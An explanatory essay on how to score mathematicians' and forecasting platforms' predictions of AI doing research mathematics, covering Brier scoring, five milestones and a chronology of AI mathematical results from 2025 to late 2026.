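# Mathematicians' forecasts of AI doing research mathematics, and how they fared

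## What counts as a forecast, and how one is scored

For decades mathematicians have predicted whether, and sometimes when, computers would take part in mathematical research by finding proofs, contributing to papers or settling famous old problems. More recently, people have made numerical forecasts on the same questions at Metaculus, Manifold and other websites that combine many users' predictions into one. In 2025 and 2026 AI systems began producing new mathematics so quickly that many of these forecasts could be checked, often years before the dates the forecasters had in mind.

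A forecast that anyone can check includes an event, a date and some degree of confidence. Much of what well-known mathematicians have said about machines lacks at least one of these, usually the date. Scoring such statements requires a rough idea of the work that machines were supposed to take over, a fixed list of events, and a rule for calculating a score from a numerical forecast and its outcome.

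### Research mathematics

Research mathematics means finding and proving new results, whereas whoever sets an exam or contest problem already knows that it has an answer. Much of the work comes before there is anything to prove. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) divides research into choosing the questions, building the definitions and theories that make them approachable, and proving the answers. Its example is the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional shapes that stood open for about a century. Grigori Perelman proved it only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a process by which they change shape. Abouzaid and colleagues invited people to test AI systems on ten questions that covered only the proving, which they consider the most measurable part.

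Work also remains after the proof. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the steps that follow, in which other mathematicians check the proof, understand it, use it and eventually put it into textbooks. Tao also regards theory building as at least as significant as problem solving. So two people who agree about which theorems a machine will prove can still disagree about whether it will be "doing mathematics".

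### Models, scaffolds and Lean

A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text until it can continue any text plausibly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Answering immediately works badly in mathematics, because an early mistake ruins everything after it. Developers therefore train some language models further to work through a problem at length before answering, and these are called reasoning models. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra computing time per problem greatly improved a Google DeepMind model's accuracy on contest problems before the gains levelled off. On PhD-level exercises, the gains levelled off at a much lower accuracy.

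A scaffold, or harness, is software around a model that makes it try, check and retry, often with many copies at once. In the scaffold that Feng and colleagues built, one copy of the model writes a solution, another looks for flaws and another repairs them, and this repeats until a solution passes the check or the attempts run out. The separate check catches mistakes that the same model missed while writing. A scaffold can also supply tools. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, lists a Python tool, a command line, web search and four runs per problem. Scaffolds matter for scoring forecasts because one forecaster may use "AI" to mean a chat window and another may use it to mean many programs working together.

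Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can cite, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Translating proofs into such a language used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days.

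A Lean check confirms that a proof proves the statement in the code, but not that this statement is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the difference with a faulty transcription of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a transcription that allows any natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a statement but reject any proof of it. If a mistake instead made the statement too easy, Lean would accept a valid proof that established very little. The same post reports that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October 2026, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

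Proper checks can settle very quickly whether a proof is correct. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

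### Five milestones

Feng and colleagues suggest grading AI's mathematical results on two scales, one for how much of the mathematics the AI did and one for how much the result matters. This is a good idea because it is hard to rank an AI that solves a minor problem alone against one that helps with a deep problem. Forecasters, however, have mostly combined the two scales, and five combinations cover most of what they said.

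1. Proving routine lemmas. A lemma is an intermediate statement on the way to a larger theorem. It is routine if the mathematician who needs it could have supplied the proof, given some time.
2. Being a trusted contributor to a paper. The AI supplies something essential, as a human co-author would, and the mathematicians can rely on it enough to hand over part of the work.
3. Settling a minor open question autonomously. Somebody has posed the question, nobody has answered it, and the ideas that settle it come from the AI, with no human hints beyond the statement of the problem.
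4. Producing an Annals-level paper autonomously, meaning one as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals.
5. Settling a famous problem, one that mathematicians in every field know by name. The clearest cases are the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, each with a one-million-dollar prize.

The milestones are numbered in the order most people would expect AI to reach them, but the actual order may differ. The author of an Annals-level paper usually has to find a question worth answering, whereas a famous problem is already posed and agreed to be important. Milestone 3 may also be easier than it sounds. Feng and colleagues tried an AI system on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open questions and concluded that many had stayed open because few people had looked at them. Milestone 4 requires someone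 to judge quality. In *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, Besiroglu (2025) left that judgment to the mathematician Daniel Litt, the other party to a bet on the matter.

Autonomy is the hardest part to define. The change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* records two difficult cases from August 2026. The first problem was whether some polynomial with rational coefficients has roots whose symmetries form a particular group, M23. Humans and AI had solved it together, and one of the humans said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI marked it "solved by humans". A day later it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of plus and minus ones with a special balance between its rows, although the team consisted of three humans and Claude. In September Epoch AI added a "human + AI"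 label for problems where AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and advised anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer to count these as AI solutions. A change like this can turn a forecast from false to true without any new mathematics. Forecasters differ about how much human help they would allow for milestone 5, so the verdict on it should state how much help the AI had.

Suppose a mathematician had told a newspaper in 2015, "In ten years computers will be doing real mathematics." A listener who spends most days on lemmas would take that to mean milestone 1. Someone thinking of a colleague would take it to mean milestone 2, and someone for whom real mathematics means the theorems people remember would take it to mean milestone 4 or 5. The remark could be right on one reading and wrong by a decade on another. Tao makes the same point with a template sentence in which some AI tools, at some expense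 and with some supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields. The full version contains the word "some" eight times, and each use needs to be replaced with something specific.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The example below uses two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben, and three events.

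| Event, by an agreed deadline | Outcome | Ada | Ada's score | Ben | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves a given lemma | 1 | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| AI settles a minor open question | 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| AI settles a famous problem | 0 | 70% | 0.49 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | | 0.15 |

Ada was closer on two of the three events but still has the worse score, because her one confident miss outweighs her two good forecasts. Both forecasters beat someone who says 50% every time, whose average is always 0.25. If Ada had said 60% for the famous problem, her average would have been about 0.14 and she would have ranked ahead, so three events are far too few to show which of two people forecasts better.

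The squaring is meant to reward honesty. A simpler rule might score forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* tests this rule on whether a fair die will show a six. Someone who gives the true chance, about 17%, averages 0.72, while someone who says 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. With the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the chance is q and states p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The stated forecast doesn't affect q(1 − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, only when p equals q.

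Brier scores from different sources aren't always comparable, because some writers add the squared gaps for both the event and its absence, which doubles the score. Honner (2023), in *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*, gets 0.98 for a 70% forecast of rain on a dry day, where the table above has 0.49. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. When an event happens, a person who gave it 1% scores 0.98 and a person who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, though the second thought it ten times less likely. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which separates the two sharply. This matters for famous problems, where sceptics tended to give very small probabilities.

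### Scoring a date or a bet

Many forecasts give a median date, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The natural score is the error in years. If the median was 2040 and the event came in 2026, the median was 14 years too late.

A median date can mislead because it leaves out the spread around it. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks about a Millennium Prize Problem. At one point its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030 and a 7.3% chance of one after January 2070. If the event came in 2027, the median would be off by more than eight years, even though the crowd had given better than one chance in four to a date before 2030. Events with a 26.5% chance are common, so that result would be only weak evidence against the forecast.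 It would be much stronger evidence against a forecast with the same median but only a 2% chance before 2030.

A pattern across many forecasts is a better test than a single forecast. If forecasters' median dates are sound, about half of the events should happen before them. If nearly all the events happen early, that is evidence that the forecast dates were too late as a group. It is weaker evidence than the number of early events would suggest, because one cause, such as a better kind of model, can bring several events forward together.

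As of December 2026, a forecast with a median of 2035 has either proved too slow, because the event has already happened, or is still open. It can't be shown to be too fast until 2035 has passed. Counting only settled forecasts would therefore overstate forecasters' tendency to be too slow, so the open ones have to be reported too.

A bet gives a probability indirectly. The break-even probability is the chance of winning at which a bet neither gains nor loses money on average, and it equals the stake divided by the stake plus the possible winnings. In Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt recalls giving Tamay Besiroglu 3:1 odds against AI reaching roughly milestone 4 by 2030, so Besiroglu's break-even probability was 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If both were betting for the money, and not partly for fun or to make a point, Besiroglu thought the chance was above 25% and Litt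 thought it was below, but the odds don't show by how much.

### Where marking goes wrong

A prediction without a date can never fail. "Computers will one day prove deep theorems" would have been as safe to say in 2020 as it was in 1960. Such a remark can get credit for its direction but not its timing.

Vague words also make forecasts hard to score, and "creative" is probably the worst of them. In February 2026 Feng and colleagues wrote that AI's successes seemed to come from technical manipulation or vast retrieval of knowledge, and that mathematicians would not call this genuine creativity, though they added that the concept is subjective. Anyone who had predicted that AI would not be creative by 2026 could cite that description to claim they were right, and could probably keep making the claim whatever AI went on to prove. "On its own" is nearly as vague. The same paper presents a research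 result whose mathematics came entirely from AI. Two months later, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) said there was no generally accepted case of AI making a discovery on its own outside highly constrained domains. It also distinguished several meanings of autonomous discovery, including an AI that pursues whatever it finds interesting itself.

A remark in an interview should be scored more leniently than a stated probability. The speaker may have had no warning of the question, and an editor may have cut the qualifications. It is fair to check whether the remark was right about the direction of change and roughly right about the decade, but the word "probably" is too vague to calculate a Brier score from. Someone who writes "5% by 2030" has chosen that number, so it can be scored strictly. Even when scoring leniently, the reader should decide what the remark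 meant from its context before looking at what happened.

Forecasting platforms avoid much of this with resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true. But when the criteria depend on formalities such as publication or authorship, a question can stay unresolved after AI has done the mathematics. The Metaculus question about Millennium Prize Problems resolves only after a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof, and Feng and colleagues say peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute considers a solution only two years after its publication, so a proof from November 2026 cannot win the prize before late 2028, even if computers have checked it. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* requires an article in the *Annals*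 to list a program as an author. The mathematicians who worked with Feng's system held that only humans should be authors, even where the AI's share would normally earn co-authorship. If other mathematicians agree, that question would stay unresolved however much AI contributed to the journal's articles.

A prediction on Metaculus stands until the forecaster changes it, so a crowd figure from the week after a breakthrough may largely reflect opinions from before it. In a crowd of 17, a few people who have stopped logging in can keep the median from moving. A quoted crowd figure is therefore of little use without the date it was read and the number of forecasters.

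People also remember forecasts selectively, repeating the ones that proved spectacularly right or wrong and forgetting the dull ones that were about right. Evidence about AI is selective in the same way. Tao complains that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, often without disclosing how many attempts they made. Feng and colleagues did publish their failures: of 200 AI answers to Erdős questions that they could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 13 correctly answered the question as intended. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (October 2026) went further and tested models on conjectures drawn at random. The equivalent for forecasts would be to collect everything a person predicted before checking any of it, which is seldom possible when people made their predictions over dinner or at the end of a lecture.

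## What AI had done in research mathematics by December 2026

Nearly everything language models had contributed to research mathematics by December 2026 came within fourteen months. In October 2025 a mathematician could get a publishable proof from ChatGPT by correcting it over several days. By late November 2026 AI had helped settle two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The dates below cover language models and the systems built around them, but not older theorem-proving programs.

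### Lemmas and collaborations

In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried ChatGPT on a question from 1983 about Yurii Nesterov's fast method for finding the lowest point of a function by computer. The method works roughly by walking downhill and building up momentum. Nobody had proved that it always settles at the bottom rather than overshooting back and forth forever. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained correct steps. Ryu fed the correct steps back to it and proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days. The full proof took a few more days.

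The correct steps meet milestone 1, proving routine lemmas. Under a looser standard, models would have met it in the summer of 2025, when Ryu found that they could fill gaps in lecture notes, but those notes covered known proofs. Ryu's experiment does not meet milestone 2, trusted contribution to a paper, because Ryu had to check everything.

Ravi Vakil of Stanford University had a better experience, working with Jim Bryan and Balázs Elek on the ways of placing a sphere inside flag varieties, a family of high-dimensional spaces. They had noticed that a pattern they expected only in the limit showed up almost immediately. Two systems built on Google's Gemini proved a simple case so cleanly that the mathematicians could see how the general argument should go. They sketched the general proof, and the AI filled in the details. Their preprint appeared on January 12, 2026, which is a reasonable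 date for milestone 2.

Most mathematicians were convinced later. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, recalls preparing a lecture for that July's International Congress of Mathematicians. In early May, several slides persuading the audience that language models could sometimes be useful in research still seemed necessary.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write programs and repeatedly improve the best ones. By late May 2025 four mathematicians had tried it on 67 problems, and Quanta Magazine reported that it slightly beat the best known answer on 23 and matched it on 36. In October five other mathematicians used it to look for large values of a quantity connected with card shuffles. They recognised a pattern of high-dimensional cubes in the code it wrote, which none of them had been looking for. AlphaEvolve searches for good examples,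 not proofs, so these results don't change the date of milestone 1.

### Erdős's questions

Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, scattered over more than a thousand papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to collect them. Some problems the site listed as open had already been solved in old papers, but nobody had noticed. The first AI successes, in the autumn of 2025, mostly came from finding such solutions, which is useful but doesn't count as settling an open question. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, for example, used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine problems and partial solutions to 11 more. Scientific American later reported that AI had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, mainly through this kind of literature search.

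The first claim that AI had gone further was refuted within hours. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, had been giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted an AI proof for problem 333, about sums of sets of whole numbers, and announced it as the first case of its kind. Another user then pointed out that Erdős had dealt with the problem in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

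Their next attempt, a solution to problem 728 that they had produced with GPT-5.2 Pro by January 4, 2026, held up. The problem asks when certain numbers divide others. Barreto used a separate AI tool, Aristotle, to verify the logic, and nobody could find an earlier proof. Tao described the solution as "more or less autonomous", since the AI had received some feedback after a first attempt, and noted that people had proved similar results by similar methods. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, he called a later solution by the same model "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Google DeepMind's team also released a paper in January with new solutions to four problems. So even if problem 728 doesn't count, milestone 3 was reached in January 2026 on almost any reading.

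The Erdős problems that AI solved were mostly easy, and failures far outnumbered successes. The Decoder cited a database of AI attempts that showed success rates of one to two percent, with the successes concentrated among the easier problems. In May a second DeepMind team announced that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 problems for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine covered seven distinct problems, because some were parts or variants of the same one. Only four of the seven were unambiguously settled. Bloom thinks many of AI's solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

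### The unit distance conjecture

The result that changed many mathematicians' minds concerned a 1946 problem that was one of Erdős's favourites. It asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a carefully rescaled grid does slightly better, with about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The C/log log n term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as *n* grows.

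On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014. A simplified version of the proof gives an explicit δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but this still disproves the conjecture because δ doesn't shrink as *n* grows.

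The proof starts from an idea in Erdős's grid. Each grid point corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1, and two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. A number system with many elements of absolute value 1 should therefore produce many unit distances. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model found enough of these elements by using a sequence of ever larger number systems from algebraic number theory, in which their number grows exponentially with the size of the system. The construction takes all the elements of a system that lie in a bounded window as its points. Adding an element of absolute value 1 to a point moves it exactly one unit, to another point of the construction unless it was near the edge. Number theorists had known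 for decades how to build such sequences, but using number systems that grow without limit on this problem was new.

OpenAI's Lijie Chen ran the model, and Sellke and Sawhney checked the proof, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Nine outside mathematicians then wrote a shorter version and verified it themselves. They reported that the model produced the mathematics in one shot and that people then used an AI coding tool to improve the exposition. One of the nine, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation." Daniel Litt, another of the nine, called it the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself, as quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Scientific American's *OpenAI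 announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* gave a similar assessment of the paper's chances at the top journal.

That makes May 20, 2026 the date for milestone 4, an Annals-level paper produced autonomously. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so this was a selected success. That matters for estimating how often the model succeeds, but one success is enough to reach the milestone. Milestone 5 is harder to argue for. Every specialist in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, as had many people outside the field, but not all mathematicians would recognise its name.

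Other mathematicians quickly used the result. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version, for real numbers, of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, which held that a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. The version for whole numbers was still open when Quanta Magazine reported this in August.

### The summer of 2026

The next claim concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is reversible in a small region around every point. The conjecture is that the map must then be reversible as a whole, by another polynomial map.

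On July 19, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented an explicit map in three-dimensional space for which this fails, and said that Claude Fable 5 had discovered it. Adamczewski and Bloom list it among the year's main AI results. A counterexample in three dimensions gives one in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged, but it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case. Claims of this sort are unusually easy to check, because a computer can multiply out the determinant and anyone can confirm that two different points land in the same place.

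It is less clear whether existing work fed into AI results on this problem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted an author whose draft had gone online without their knowledge in January 2025. The author understood that AI models had later absorbed the draft, and a student had asked an AI how it related to a seven-page AI paper on the Jacobian problem. The quotation doesn't mention Alpöge's counterexample, so it is only weak evidence of where the counterexample came from.

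On August 1 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, had solved what it called "ten major open problems" in mathematics and theoretical computer science, three of them Erdős problems. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quoted the company's description of several as being of broad interest across mathematics. The quality of the ten results matters little for dating the milestones, since milestone 4 already had a date and none of the ten was a Millennium problem, but they make it harder to treat the unit distance result as a fluke. By then Bloom, who had often criticised the use of Erdős problems as a measure of AI, counted three AI solutions to problems famous in their fields, and called them "a watershed moment".

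### Navier–Stokes, with and without a push

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Millennium problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether it can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute's formulation allows an outside force to push the fluid, as long as the force is also smooth. Without that condition the question would be trivial, because an infinite push can produce an infinite speed.

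On September 8 OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen under a smooth outside force. The whole proof was formalized in Lean (Computational Complexity, 2026). *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about related work with Alpöge, which built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. Buckmaster and Alpöge had Lean-verified proofs of three results and were holding back a fourth, about a variant of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, until Lean finished checking it. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

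The September proof settles a Millennium problem as literally stated, and so meets milestone 5. Some people will find it unsatisfying, because the more natural question is whether a fluid can blow up without an external force. On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster answered that question too, with heavy use of AI. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the strategy as one of the routes that experts had expected to work. First, a computer finds an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales. Then rigorous error estimates show that an exact solution lies close to it and blows up in the same way.

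They and Matei Coiculescu also proved blowup for the Euler equations, which describe an idealised fluid with no friction. Both proofs have Lean versions. Tao considered the Euler paper readable for humans. The Navier–Stokes paper was readable in a technical sense but still needed a proper write-up.

### October's 722 manuscripts and a quantum conjecture

OpenAI's largest release came on October 6. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported solutions or progress on 372 problems, while Quanta Magazine counted 377. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the company had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. The rate on Erdős problems in January was one or two percent, but the two collections differ and "progress"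 is a weaker standard than a solution.

The withdrawals came the next day, after a sign error turned up in three of the 722 manuscripts. Nobody can read 722 research papers in a day, and fewer than half came with Lean code, so the error rate among the rest was still unknown.

Some mathematicians objected to the release itself. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring the norms of research generally, as well as a request from an advisory group on mathematics and AI that frontier companies not test advanced problems on internal models. This objection is about OpenAI's conduct and has no bearing on whether the proofs are right.

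In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about a long list of data by reading as few entries as possible. For certain specially structured lists, a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. The conjecture says that quantum computers have no such exponential advantage on most random lists. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the startup's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through and understood it. The proof is another good candidate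 for milestone 4.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Riemann's zeta function takes one complex number and returns another. The inputs for which it returns zero control how the prime numbers are spread out. Some of these zeros are easy to find and unimportant, and the Riemann hypothesis says that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. This means that the number of primes up to *x* stays very close to what a standard formula predicts. Up to 10²⁰ there are about 2.2 billion billion primes, and under the hypothesis the formula is off by less than 20 billion. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems beginning "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", all of which now hold without the "if".

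AI's first notable result on the zeta function came in August 2026. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the function's important zeros have real part 1/2. Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of them do. Claude soon gave up on that and instead raised the proven percentage to 67.2%. Howlett's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* describes a search in which Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 subordinate copies of itself to vet its approaches. James Maynard of Oxford thought the result contained "a new real idea". But even a proof for 100% of the zeros would not settle the hypothesis, because exceptions can exist and still make up 0% of an infinite collection.

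The October release came closer to the Riemann hypothesis. It included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of all the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. It follows that the error in the prime count is at most about *x* raised to a fixed power less than 1, which nobody had been able to prove for any such power. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł thinks that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this weaker one. Within two weeks, Radziwiłł and other experts had begun working through the proof. They found that it connected well-known ideas in a surprising way and needed no new concepts. A month after the Navier–Stokes result, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called the new proof the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics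 so far.

On November 20 Alpöge released the proof of the full hypothesis. Claude had found it with Alpöge's guidance, which Alpöge said came mostly in the early stages. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which gives similarly precise information about primes of a particular form, such as those ending in 7.

The online guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument. The hard part is an estimate showing that certain weighted counts of primes never exceed their expected value by much more than the square root of *x*, throughout long ranges of *x* that start as far out as one likes. This part draws on a great deal of modern number theory, while the rest is comparatively standard. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, the counts would exceed this limit somewhere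 in those ranges, which the estimate rules out. The zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so there can be none to the left of it either, and they must all lie on the line.

The community's certificate of November 21 covers the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't mention the generalized version. To guard against malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines, the checkers worked on an export of the proof that could not run anything. The checks also guarded against a flaw in Lean's own logic. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

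*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks that covered both hypotheses. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million declarations. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports similar results, obtained within hours of the release.

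On November 25 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A more readable edition ran to 300,000 lines. The theorem statements were identical to those in the first version, and by the next day the shorter proof had passed all of Rubinstein's checks, including those by six separate checking programs.

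A proof that people can follow was taking longer. Rubinstein posted a 265-page working draft, written with three AI systems, that reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements. It doesn't fully prove any of them, and it relies on the Lean proof for some of what it needs. The checks had settled that the Lean proof was correct, but not whether a proof that nobody has yet understood achieves what mathematicians want. The prize was also undecided. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, quotes the Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from before AI and that discussions were continuing.

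### What was still missing

None of these results is a new theory, meaning a set of definitions and methods that other mathematicians build on. The unit distance proof and the quasi-Riemann proof both combined existing ideas. Tao's first impression of the proof of the generalized hypothesis was that it used the full power of modern developments in two established areas of number theory and geometry. But people had only begun to digest that proof, and might still find a new theory in it. In August several mathematicians had told Understanding AI that they expected theory-building to remain beyond AI. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was sceptical of that and compared it to earlier claims about what AI would never do.

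Claude stopped working on the Riemann hypothesis and, without being told to, switched to a question about the percentage of zeros. Andrew Sutherland of MIT took this as further evidence that AI can do interesting research beyond solving the problems people give it. But the new question was closely related to the original one, and mathematicians already cared about the answer.

By early December there were also no reports that the *Annals* had accepted a paper written by AI. This is very weak evidence about the quality of AI's papers, because peer review is slow and the unit distance paper was less than seven months old. That paper also listed OpenAI as its only author, which might be an obstacle to acceptance however good the mathematics is.

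Finally, the successes don't show that AI could solve most open problems on request. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 of the most interesting open Erdős problems, with $300 to spend on each, the best system solved 3% and the others solved none.

### Dates for the five milestones

In the dates below, milestone 3 comes eight days before milestone 2, so AI settled a minor question largely alone before there was a clear case of mathematicians trusting it with part of a paper. The gap is too short to mean much, and the order would reverse if Ryu's collaboration with ChatGPT counted as such a case.

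The table dates milestone 5 to September 8, because the forced Navier–Stokes proof answers a Millennium problem as the Clay Institute posed it. The proof is also the best candidate for a famous problem that AI settled without human guidance, though the dispute over credit makes that uncertain. The two famous results of November 20 are much harder to dispute, either on the fame of the problems or on the mathematics, but people guided the AI in both. Forecasts that AI would help settle a famous problem therefore came true by November 20 at the latest. Whether AI has done so entirely alone depends on what OpenAI's agents started from.

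| Milestone | Earliest defensible date | Result | Grounds for another date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine lemmas | October 2025 | Steps in Ryu's proof about Nesterov's method | Summer 2025, if filling gaps in known proofs counts |
| 2. Trusted contributor to a paper | January 12, 2026 | Preprint by Vakil, Bryan and Elek | October 2025, if the AI need not be reliable; mid-2026 or later, if most mathematicians have to trust it |
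| 3. Minor open question, autonomously | January 4, 2026 | Erdős problem 728 | Later in January 2026, if feedback on a first attempt rules it out |
| 4. Annals-level paper, autonomously | May 20, 2026 | Unit distance conjecture disproved | Still open, if the *Annals* has to accept the paper |
| 5. Famous problem | September 8, 2026 | Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force | July 19, 2026, if the Jacobian conjecture is famous enough; November 20, 2026, if an outside force or disputed credit rules out the September proof |

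## The view that machines would find proofs by search and outdo mathematicians

The people who expected the most from machines usually started from the definition of a proof. In a formal language, a proof is a finite string of symbols, and a simple program can check that every step follows from earlier ones. A computer could therefore generate every possible string, shortest first, and check each one. If a statement has a proof, this procedure eventually finds it. So machines can find proofs in principle, and the disagreement is about how long they need.

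Suppose there are ten possible moves at each step and the shortest proof takes 30 steps. That makes 10³⁰ sequences of moves, and a computer that tries a billion a second would need about 30 trillion years. If good judgment rules out eight of the ten moves at each step, only about a billion sequences remain, and the same computer finishes in about a second. Mathematicians find long proofs without trying 10³⁰ sequences, so they must have some way of ruling out nearly all the bad moves. The optimists argued that a program could copy or learn whatever mathematicians do, and that its speed and memory would then let it outdo them.

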